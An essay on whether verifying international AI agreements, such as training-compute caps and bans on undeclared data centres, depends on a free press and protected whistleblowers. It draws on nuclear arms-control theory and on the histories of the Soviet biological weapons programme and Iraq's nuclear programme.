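# Whether verifying AI commitments depends on open societies with a free press and protected whistleblowers

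## What is to be verified, and what openness could add

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreed commitment. Arms control treaties have relied on it for decades. A treaty on artificial intelligence would probably need it too, because a government that holds back its own AI projects loses ground if its rivals secretly continue theirs. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the task to checking a nuclear-armed adversary when the available information about its conduct may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. The inspected state is the state whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks it.

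Treaty verifiers get evidence from inspectors, satellites and instruments, and in some countries also from journalists, courts, campaigners and employees who speak up. A state without a free press or protected whistleblowers may therefore be harder to check, though how much harder depends on what it has promised.

### Four kinds of commitment

The first kind of promise is a cap on training compute. Training an AI model is a long calculation on specialised chips, and developers measure its size by counting the arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is strict enough to rule out the training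 of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A state could instead promise tests before deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of requiring developers to measure how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, developers would have to reduce it and show through further tests that they had done so before releasing the model widely.

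States might also agree to have no undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues would ban any concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule supports the cap on training, which a single large hidden site would make worthless. Baker and colleagues use a peak rate of roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second for an H100. At half that rate, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would need little more than a day.

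The last promise is to do no banned research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues, a training run at the permitted limit in three years will achieve as much as a run with 27 times the computing would today. Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence (AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks) or that would undermine verification. They would check the ban through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

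### Declared and undeclared activity

Declared activity is what a state has reported to the verifier. When a government reports a training run at a named data centre, inspectors know where to go and what they should find. They can repeat parts of the calculation, or compare the power the chips drew with the power the reported work would need. Baker and colleagues see two ways to cheat here. A violator could report something false, or truthfully report something that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices.

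Undeclared activity gives inspectors no such starting point. A state might use chips the verifier knows about for unreported work, or keep a data centre the verifier has never heard of. To rule out a hidden data centre, inspectors have to search a whole country and have good reason to conclude that there is none.

Nuclear inspectors learned this distinction from experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, separates the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. According to its safeguards glossary, the agency strengthened its methods in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Completeness is still hard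 to establish. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity.

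The distinction between correct and complete declarations also applies to the four AI commitments, though a single commitment can require both. A verifier needs only a correct declaration to confirm that a developer ran a required test on a reported model, but needs a complete one to confirm that nobody deployed an untested model. Verifying a rule against undeclared data centres also requires a complete declaration. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling monitored chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will become impossible before controlling monitored ones does.

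### A probability of detection

No verifier can be certain, because inspectors check samples, instruments have margins of error, and a government that means to cheat will study both. The IAEA states in its glossary that absolute assurance is not possible, and it plans its work around detection probabilities. It may set a required chance of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" within a given time. For plutonium that quantity is 8 kilograms, and the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that much. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance, ideally before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

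A rational violator will take the route least likely to be discovered, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 times in 100 but a hidden data centre only 20 times in 100. The chance of detecting a violation would then be roughly 20 per cent, and better instruments at declared sites would not raise it. Openness would therefore add much only if it improved detection where the system is weakest.

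### Open societies and closed states

An open society here means a state where independent media, civil society, courts and legislatures can obtain or publish information the government would rather hide. In a closed state, these institutions are absent or the government controls them. Most countries fall somewhere in between, and a country can be more open about some subjects than others. Its newspapers may report freely on business, for example, while its laws punish anyone who discloses military work. Companies can restrict information too. Baker and colleagues mention reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

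Openness in this sense is separate from willingness to accept inspection. Either an open or a closed state can admit inspectors to its data centres or refuse them.

Open channels matter to a verifier even when they turn up nothing, because the absence of reports is stronger evidence of compliance when a violation would probably have been reported. A verifier might think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a hidden data centre. If such a site had an 80 per cent chance of coming to light within a year, a year without any report should lower the verifier's estimate to about 5 per cent. If that chance were only 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI projects.

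### The channels, and what each could reveal

Journalists could report a building site that no government declared, an unexplained purchase of chips, or the release of a model that had skipped its tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, uses news as one starting point for finding data centres, according to its *Methodology*. Baker and colleagues nonetheless class news and social media as supplementary evidence. A careful violator can keep a project out of both, and the economic or military effects of a forbidden system may become visible only after the harm is done.

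Civil groups piece such scraps together. Epoch AI combined permits, satellite images and other open sources in a public database of the largest data centres, whose size had until then been opaque, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch, looking only for large sites, identified facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Knowing who owns the chips narrows a verifier's search, though it doesn't reveal where they are.

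Building and power permits can supply a data centre's address. They may also list its expected electricity use and its generators or cooling plant, from which an analyst can estimate how many chips it could run, but not what those chips are computing. Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how analysts can combine sources. According to TechSpot, Epoch's researchers observed connected gas turbines that xAI had placed across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. They cited satellite images and Musk's statement that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating.

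A firm with outside investors may have to publish its capital spending and large supply contracts, which an analyst can compare with the computing capacity it has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest checks of this sort. For example, a major AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would invite questions. However, accountants can forge documents, and a state laboratory may have no shareholders to report to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

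Court and legislative records can contain information that no one disclosed voluntarily. A dismissed engineer's lawsuit might bring internal messages about an abandoned safety test into evidence, and a dispute with neighbours might expose a data centre's power contract. Legislators could question a minister about a computing budget that matches no declared project. These records tend to come out late, and when national security is at stake, a judge may seal the file or a committee may meet in private.

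Whistleblowers could help verify all four commitments. They may matter most for banned research, because an algorithm takes up almost no space and requires no construction. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers and engineers could notice that a declaration misstates where a model came from, while a hidden data centre would involve construction and maintenance workers, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and procurement staff. The credits for large models give some idea of how many people might know of a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. A government intent on cheating would use fewer people and choose them for loyalty, and automating AI engineering could shrink the group further.

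Permits, filings and most open-source research concern buildings, chips and money. They could help a great deal in finding a large undeclared data centre, but very little in finding a rack of 16 chips in an office basement. Evidence of a skipped test or a forbidden experiment comes mainly from the people who were there and their internal documents.

### Four kinds of insider

A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation to a domestic authority or an outside body. A defector leaves the country and then discloses what they know. A spy secretly passes information to a foreign intelligence service. An interviewed employee answers inspectors' questions because the state has agreed to make its staff available, and may unintentionally reveal a violation through a contradiction or a bad lie.

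Only the whistleblower depends on legal protection at home. A defector needs a way out and a country willing to accept them. A spy is already breaking the law and relies on not being caught, so spying may be effective without the inspected state's cooperation, as Baker and colleagues observe of intelligence work generally. The interviewed employee relies on the treaty for the inspectors' right to ask questions and for whatever safety they can guarantee afterwards.

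Treaty drafters can deliberately make whistleblowers less dependent on sympathetic courts at home, for example by promising them asylum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes guarantees of asylum for whistleblowers, reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral locations. Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowing among the methods that states can use unilaterally. That is reasonable for a cash reward or an anonymous channel run from abroad, but much less reasonable for the job protection on the same list, which a foreign government cannot give to someone employed in the inspected state.

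### Helpful, necessary or replaceable

Openness could help verification without being necessary for it. It helps if a verifier with access to a free press and protected whistleblowers is more likely to detect a violation than the same verifier without them. A single violation that reporters exposed is evidence that openness can help, but it doesn't show that openness is necessary, because inspectors might have found it later. Openness is necessary only if no workable set of other methods can reach the level of confidence the parties require. If others had verified a closed state's compliance to that level, that would be strong evidence against necessity, at least for the kind of commitment involved.

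Technical methods might substitute for openness in some cases. Harack points to computing techniques that let one party run an agreed test on another's private data and learn only the result. The British AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. Harack doubts that the present technology would withstand a determined attack by a great power, but a stronger version might let a secretive state prove what it did on declared chips without relying on journalists or whistleblowers. The test would not cover a data centre the state had never declared, because it would have no data from there.

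## Theoretical arguments for and against relying on openness

The argument over openness dates back to the atomic bomb. Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb thought no treaty could control it unless countries opened themselves to one another and citizens reported violations. Others have replied that inspectors with enough access can check any state, whatever its form of government. Since the spread of the internet, many specialists have preferred a middle view, that public information is a useful supplement but other evidence can partly replace it.

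### Openness as a condition of control

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who advised the wartime bomb project, argued for openness in a memorandum to President Roosevelt in July 1944. He wrote that preventing a secret arms race would require an openness about industry and military preparations that nations would hardly accept without a guarantee of common security in return. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he asked for universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, civilian or military. Bohr published both texts in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), where he called for an "open world". Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr held this view absolutely.

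Bohr was asking mainly for openness between nations, and inspectors could supply much of that. He thought the production of bomb material was distinctive enough to control efficiently if supervisors had a guaranteed right to enter. Other scientists wanted citizens to help with verification. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea that civil society should help verify nuclear treaties to the physicist Leo Szilard. He wrote the essay "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?" for *One World or None*, a collection by Compton, Bohr and colleagues (1946). At the time, Szilard believed that international inspection could prevent the production of atomic bombs, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

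Szilard (1961) wrote in *On Disarmament* that even a virtually unlimited number of foreign inspectors could not, on their own, find bombs and rockets that the Soviet government wanted to hide. He proposed that the American president go on television and tell citizens, especially scientists and engineers, that they had a patriotic duty to look for secret violations and report them to an international commission. Anyone who revealed a major violation would receive a million dollars tax-free and could take it abroad.

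In the late 1950s Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, and the arms control researcher Lewis Bohn independently proposed what Melman called "inspection by the people". Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour. In an article that Bansak (2012) quotes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Melman argued that so many people would know about a major violation that a leak from any one of them would be enough to thwart it. Bohn called the approach "non-physical inspection" because it aimed to detect knowledge in people's minds.

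According to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971), Bohn suggested making it a crime not to report a violation, and others wanted to offer rewards or resettlement abroad to people who reported one. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included a reporting scheme in *World Peace Through World Law*, their 1958 plan for general disarmament. Interest faded in the 1960s as the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites let governments watch each other without relying on people to report violations.

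Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later co-founded the Pugwash disarmament movement, revived the idea in 1992 under the name "societal verification". He thought that better instruments might never be enough to rule out secret activity. According to Al-Sayed and colleagues, he expected insiders to notice suspicious recruitment, purchases and laboratory work, while people living near nuclear sites could watch construction, transport and environmental effects. Under his proposal, a treaty would oblige citizens to report their own state's violations, give them the right to do so and protect them afterwards. He wanted national law to include the same right and duty. The negotiators of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty did not adopt a clause modelled on his proposal.

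These writers hoped that a treaty could create the openness it needed, and none of them thought that verification could work only in existing democracies. Szilard discussed this with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in October 1960 and, after further conversations in Moscow, was convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider letting its citizens report violations. He was less sure that the government could make the system work, because Soviet citizens might find it hard to believe that any agency would hide bombs against the government's orders, and so might not know what to make of an appeal to look for them. Even after a government legalises reporting, it may need years to persuade people that reporting is safe.

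### Inspection whatever the regime

The opposing view is that a verifier needs access, which a government can grant without freeing its press. The reasoning behind this view comes from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), which points out that a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side see enough of its territory, so weapons programmes are not inherently hard to observe. If inspectors could enter any place at any time without notice, they would be certain to detect cheating, and neither side would have to trust the other.

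Some arms limits can be verified without inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without providing for inspections, because shipyards built these ships in the open over several years. However, Coe and Vaynman list media reports as well as espionage among the ways governments kept watch, so the treaties don't show that verification can work without the press.

Melman also gives this position some support. His main finding was that inspection could work without being perfect, by making evasion extremely difficult. A modern weapon has many specialised components, so a violator would have to hide work at many points at once, while inspectors would need to succeed at only a few. But Melman used the United States as his model. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union had no independent workers' organisations, had long taught its people to keep information secret,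 and published no industrial statistics as detailed as the American ones. He expected inspectors to adjust their methods to such differences, but he based his estimate of what inspection could achieve on a country where a researcher could learn a great deal from public sources.

### Openness as one source among several

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) takes the middle position. The group, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, redefined societal verification to mean that governments or international organisations use information that individuals and expert communities produce. It said it did not want to turn citizens into whistleblowers or amateur spies. In the paper's opening scenario, a blogger posts a satellite image of an unexplained building, and specialists around the world work out what it might be. Meanwhile, officials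 consult spy satellites, read the local press, search photo-sharing sites and ask suppliers whether anyone has tried to buy sensitive materials, before governments make the final judgement.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative separates observing, which means collecting information that people already produce for other reasons, from mobilising, which means asking them to produce more. Observing demands much less courage from those people. Someone who posts a photograph of a construction site hasn't decided to inform on their government and may not know that the picture matters. Observing still requires a country where people can post such pictures, and the group lists censorship and faked data among the problems researchers need to solve.

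If openness is only one source of information, other sources might replace it. Melman recommended using several methods on each problem because their limitations differ. By the same reasoning, a satellite can replace a journalist who notices a new building, but not an engineer who knows what happens inside it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies, and their distinction helps to explain what citizens add. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, complain about it and seek a remedy.

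In routine treaty inspections, inspectors choose which sites to visit and can measure how much they have covered, but the cost grows with the number of sites. Relying on complaints costs less and can reveal violations in places the verifier would never have thought to visit, since someone at any workplace may notice one. But if no complaint arrives, the verifier cannot immediately tell whether there was nothing to report or nobody dared to report it.

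Portnoy identified four conditions for a system of popular reporting. Enough people must be willing to report, they must have a secure way to do it, they must be likely to learn of a violation and recognise it, and the authority receiving their reports must be able to check them. The groups that complain to Congress can usually rely on lawyers, newspapers and courts. A closed state can remove most of this support while still admitting inspectors on schedule.

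Portnoy judged willingness the hardest condition to meet. He doubted that anyone could deliver a reward to an informer, or protect the informer's right to leave, if a hostile government objected. A legal duty to report would not solve the problem either, because people who receive contradictory instructions tend to do nothing.

He suggested using the ordinary post for secure communication. The international authority would send itself test letters from all over the country and treat missing or damaged ones as evidence of violations. This would catch a government that destroyed letters, but not one that carefully opened them, noted the sender and delivered them, which is the greater danger to a whistleblower.

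Whether citizens recognize a violation depends on how many people it involves and how open their society is. Portnoy thought that under a treaty allowing each superpower more than 1,500 missiles, many thousands of citizens would know if either built enough to upset the balance. Under a total ban, however, a small group of scientists and politicians might assemble three or four warheads that fit into suitcases. Workers in a closed society may also contribute to a violation without understanding it, because their superiors tell them only what they need for their own task. Portnoy proposed advertising the signs of a violation in technical journals, which would again work only if the government let people read them.

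### The transparency-security trade-off

Governments have often refused to give inspectors the access they would need. Coe and Vaynman argue that they refuse because access that reveals whether a state is arming also reveals other information about it, which the monitoring side could use in an arms race or a war.

They set this out in a model with two states, a verifier and an inspected state that may arm in secret. In each period, the verifier either takes a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces, or offers a settlement of the dispute. The inspected state decides whether to allow monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in that period with probability *λ*. If it fails, the verifier detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when the inspected state allows monitoring.

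An agreement saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict. Call this saving *S*. The verifier can use up to that amount to reward compliance, and withdraw the reward if cheating comes to light. Cheating comes to light either because the new weapons appear or because the verifier detects the work beforehand. Let *G* be what the inspected state gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and let *δ* be the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one. A deal can then deter secret arming if

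*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the reward the state should expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain from arming minus the cost. Raising *τ* increases only the left side, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches some minimum. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher when a state can arm quickly or when the new weapons would make a large difference.

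If satellites and spies give the verifier that chance of detection, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise the inspected state has to give inspectors access, and the more they learn, the better the verifier's prospects in a conflict. Beyond a certain level of access, the verifier would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement, so the inspected state will not allow that much. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. An agreement is then possible only if the inspected state can safely give enough access to satisfy the verifier.

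Without the trade-off, the two states in the model can always reach an agreement, and their monitoring never has to be perfect. Agreement is difficult because of what states give up when they allow access. People who believe inspection can work under any regime may be right about what inspectors could detect but too optimistic about what governments will let them see.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on interwar negotiations, the Cold War and Iraq, which obstructed inspectors after 1991 because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, because inspectors have to look in more places and more closely. AI chips fit that description fairly well. A verifier can reduce the problem by using instruments that reveal only the relevant fact. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range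 missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without exposing the design of the permitted ones.

Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone knows as soon as arming succeeds, but a government might use a forbidden AI system in secret. Deterrence would then depend entirely on detection. They also assume that the verifier never receives a false alarm, which is unrealistic for any system that invites reports from the public.

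### Why inspection costs a closed state more

Coe and Vaynman compare two hypothetical states that receive the same inspections. In the first, a free press reports on the economy, politics and armed forces, and civilian companies own the inspected sites, so inspectors learn little that a foreign reader did not already know. In the second, the state controls the press and the military owns the sites. The same number of visits would reveal more of this state's secrets, because inspectors might discover how well its economy is doing, how corrupt its officials are or whether its officers are loyal.

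A closed state also gains less from mutual inspection, because it can already read an open rival's newspapers, budgets and company reports without conceding anything. Soviet analysts could consult the US Census Bureau's detailed figures, while American analysts had nothing comparable on Soviet industry. An agreement that gives both sides identical inspection rights is therefore an unequal exchange, and the closed state has reason to demand something extra or refuse. In *Time for Union of the Free* (1948), Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, suspected that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because free inspection would have shown how weak it was militarily.

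Bohr had noticed the imbalance too. In his letter he conceded that opening up would require greater changes from countries that had built new social systems "in temporary seclusion", and he asked other nations to help them. But he also told the American government that a country refusing an offer of mutual openness would be confessing a lack of confidence in its own cause, which a closed government could easily have taken as a threat.

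Open states also have secrets, which weakens the argument. Coe and Vaynman show from cabinet papers that Britain resisted inspection in the early 1930s because its military stocks had fallen dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. Britain's free press had not revealed the shortage. American officials worried that inspectors would show Japan how poorly defended the Philippines were. For AI, the usual advantage of civilian ownership may be small, since private developers have valuable designs and algorithms to protect.

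Where the imbalance exists, it harms verification in two ways. In an open state, the press and the public may make detection likely enough that a verifier will accept fewer inspections. A closed state needs more inspections to inspire the same confidence, and each inspection is a greater burden on it.

### What a verifier can infer from silence

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much inspection can compensate for a lack of openness. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is violating an agreement. A violation has a 60 per cent chance of leaking within the year in an open state and a 10 per cent chance in a closed one. The verifier can also send inspectors, who catch 80 per cent of violations in either state, whether or not the violations leak. Assume for now that nobody makes false reports.

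If 100 of 1,000 open states of this kind are violators and 60 of the violations leak, 40 violators remain among the 940 states with no reported violation, or 4.3 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 closed states are also violators but only 10 violations leak, 90 violators remain among the 990 states with no reported violation, or 9.1 per cent. If inspectors then catch four-fifths of the remaining violators, 8 are left among 908 open states and 18 among 918 closed ones.

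| Chance of a violation | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 10% |
| After a year without a leak | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| After an inspection finds nothing, ignoring leaks | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| After both | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The inspected closed state has a lower risk than the uninspected open state. If the parties can tolerate a 2 per cent risk, they can manage without openness. If they insist on 0.9 per cent, inspectors in the closed state would have to catch about 91 per cent of violations instead of 80.

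The result depends heavily on good inspection. If the violation were a hidden data centre that inspectors would find only 20 per cent of the time, the remaining risk would be 3.4 per cent in the open state and 7.4 per cent in the closed one. Openness reduces the risk by the most percentage points where inspection is weak.

The example also assumes that leaks and inspections fail independently. But a government that gives a secret project to a small, loyal team in a remote place makes both less likely to expose it. In the extreme case, the 80 violators that inspectors catch include all 60 whose secrets would have leaked. Twenty violators then escape both methods, and the risk after a clean inspection and a year of silence is 2.2 per cent in open and closed states alike. That is the same as after inspection alone, so openness adds nothing. If leaks instead tend to expose what inspectors miss,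 as when an engineer reports an unlisted building, openness is worth more than the table shows.

False reports weaken the evidence from leaks. Suppose that a fifth of the compliant open states are also falsely accused during the year. There would be 180 false accusations and 60 true ones, so only one report in four would be true. The chance that a state with no report against it is violating would rise slightly, from 4.3 to 5.3 per cent. The larger problem is the work of checking 240 reports, and a violator could add to it by planting false ones.

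Portnoy thought an authority could cope with this. He pointed to the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the accused government for comments. He proposed that the international authority pass reports of arms violations to a rival of the accused state, which would compare them with its own intelligence before anyone confronted that state. This would be efficient, but it would give the rival a lot of influence over which complaints went forward, and informants might reasonably fear that their names would spread.

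Nobody knows the real leak rates, but Szilard devised a way to measure one. The American government would appoint committees of three to seven people to hide real bombs and rockets around the country. The committees could lie, cheat and threaten to protect the secret, and would earn a bonus equal to their salaries for as long as they kept it. Citizens who found the weapons would receive a reward. The government would deposit a sealed description of each hidden weapon with the international commission, mixed with empty envelopes so that nobody could tell how many weapons there were. Other nations could open a random sample of the envelopes from time to time and work out how long weapons usually stayed hidden. Szilard argued that an illegal bomb would be as likely to be found as a planted one, so if planted bombs rarely stayed hidden for more than a year or two, other nations need not worry.

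The scheme would also keep people alert, since they would occasionally find something. But the government knows which bombs belong to the game, so it could let citizens find those and reserve its harshest threats for anyone who came near the others. A closed state could do this more easily than an open one, so a good score in a closed state would be weaker evidence.

### Selective attention

Critics of societal verification object that outside observers do not watch all states equally. According to Al-Sayed and colleagues, most of the groups that analyse satellite images and other public sources are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to study countries their own governments already regard as threats. This focus is self-reinforcing, because official suspicion leads analysts to buy images of a particular site, the media report what they find, politicians call for an investigation,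 and the investigation raises new questions about the same country. The cycle rests on an assumption that whatever a state hides must be dangerous.

People in the countries under observation raise a related objection. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* (Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim), a discussion between contributors from Malaysia, India and Egypt, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan argues that many people in developing countries see arms control as an instrument of Western domination. Those who took part in societal verification might look unpatriotic and anger officials even if they broke no law, and she thinks it may be irresponsible to encourage them in some places. The Egyptian contributor, Ibrahim Said Ibrahim, asks whether promoting societal verification in the Middle East could lead some people to conceal relevant information.

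Supporters of Rotblat's idea can reply that these objections apply to foreigners looking in from above, whereas he wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account. Al-Sayed and colleagues consider this the essential feature of his vision and warn that without it such monitoring may spread distrust. They suggest involving communities that live with uranium mining and nuclear waste, and drawing on countries such as Brazil, which has its own observation satellites and has signed but not ratified the nuclear ban treaty. Selective attention also doesn't make a finding false, since a photograph of an undeclared plant is evidence regardless of why someone looked for it.

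The reply is less convincing for violations that nobody finds. Citizens can hold their governments to account only where they are free to do so, so a system of domestic reporting would expose open states more often than closed ones, and a simple count of exposed violations would make open states look worse. Foreign analysts partly correct for this by concentrating on closed states, but they may neglect their own governments and allies. The chance of a leak depends on both press freedom and whether anyone is looking, so a verifier that is reassured by a lack of leaks has to estimate both.

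## Weapons programmes that closed states concealed

The Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria each promised to do without a class of weapons and then hid weapons work from the outside world for about a decade or longer, although many people must have known something about it. Supporters of openness can cite all three cases. But inspection was weak or missing for much of that time, so better inspection might also have exposed the programmes sooner.

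### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and points out that this one has no formal inspection process. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations, but otherwise the members largely take each other's word that they are complying.

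After signing the convention, the Soviet Union maintained its programme and secretly expanded it for decades, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome*. Many of the laboratories belonged to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that the programme had employed tens of thousands of people, though most probably knew only their own part. Melman had expected a secret shared this widely to leak, but no senior insider is known to have told the outside world from 1975, when the convention came into force, until 1989.

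An accident came close to exposing the programme. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million some 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the authorities acted on this explanation. Posters warned people about uninspected meat, police shot stray dogs, and officials at highway checkpoints burned meat arriving from the south. Clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, about 80 per cent of whom took it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, though those authorities might have saved more lives had they known.

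Word of the outbreak reached other countries within months, in the autumn of 1979, and Western newspapers reported it early the next year, but its cause stayed in dispute for much longer. American intelligence agencies blamed spores from a military laboratory in the city but could not prove it. The American government had also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies in South-East Asia of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain", samples of which turned out to be bee droppings. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States with a detailed account of 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths. Four of the scientists who later disproved this account heard it in person and thought it plausible but in need of more evidence.

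Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to Paris. The British and American governments raised his information privately with Moscow and in 1991 were allowed to visit some of the laboratories, where their hosts denied making weapons. Alibek, who had held a senior post in the programme, moved to the United States in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and described what he knew of it.

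By then the Russian press had become much freer. From 1990, several publications interviewed Sverdlovsk physicians who doubted the story about the meat. Officials at the military laboratory told reporters that in 1979 they had been developing a better vaccine and knew of no escape. In late 1991, Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, ordered an inquiry. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause", but the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament publicly doubted this.

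The proof came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been trying for years to bring independent scientists to the city. His team arrived in June 1992 and worked from a list of 68 people who had died, which a member of parliament passed on. The Russian government had compiled the list from KGB records to compensate the families. The researchers read gravestones, obtained notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead.

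They then worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that ran south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Some patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory into the air on 2 April.

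Some of this evidence had been available abroad all along. The weather records were in an American archive, and the team bought a satellite photograph of the city from a company. Outsiders had lacked the names of the dead and the freedom to ask their families where the victims had been. Sverdlovsk is good evidence that openness can help, because local reporters, a legislator and ordinary citizens all contributed.

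The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is weaker evidence that openness alone would have proved a treaty violation. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, but acknowledged that nobody had yet established what the laboratory was doing. The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, so an accident could have been consistent with the laboratory's claim that it was working on a vaccine. The purpose of the wider programme became clear only when insiders explained it.

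### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to make nuclear weapons and accepting inspections by the IAEA. Before 1991 the inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, at the locations it had given. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. It did some of this work at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

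Iraq's nuclear weapons programme employed thousands of people. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq hid the programme's extent from American intelligence and came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons. The lack of a free press was only one of several reasons the secret lasted, since inspections and national technical means had also failed.

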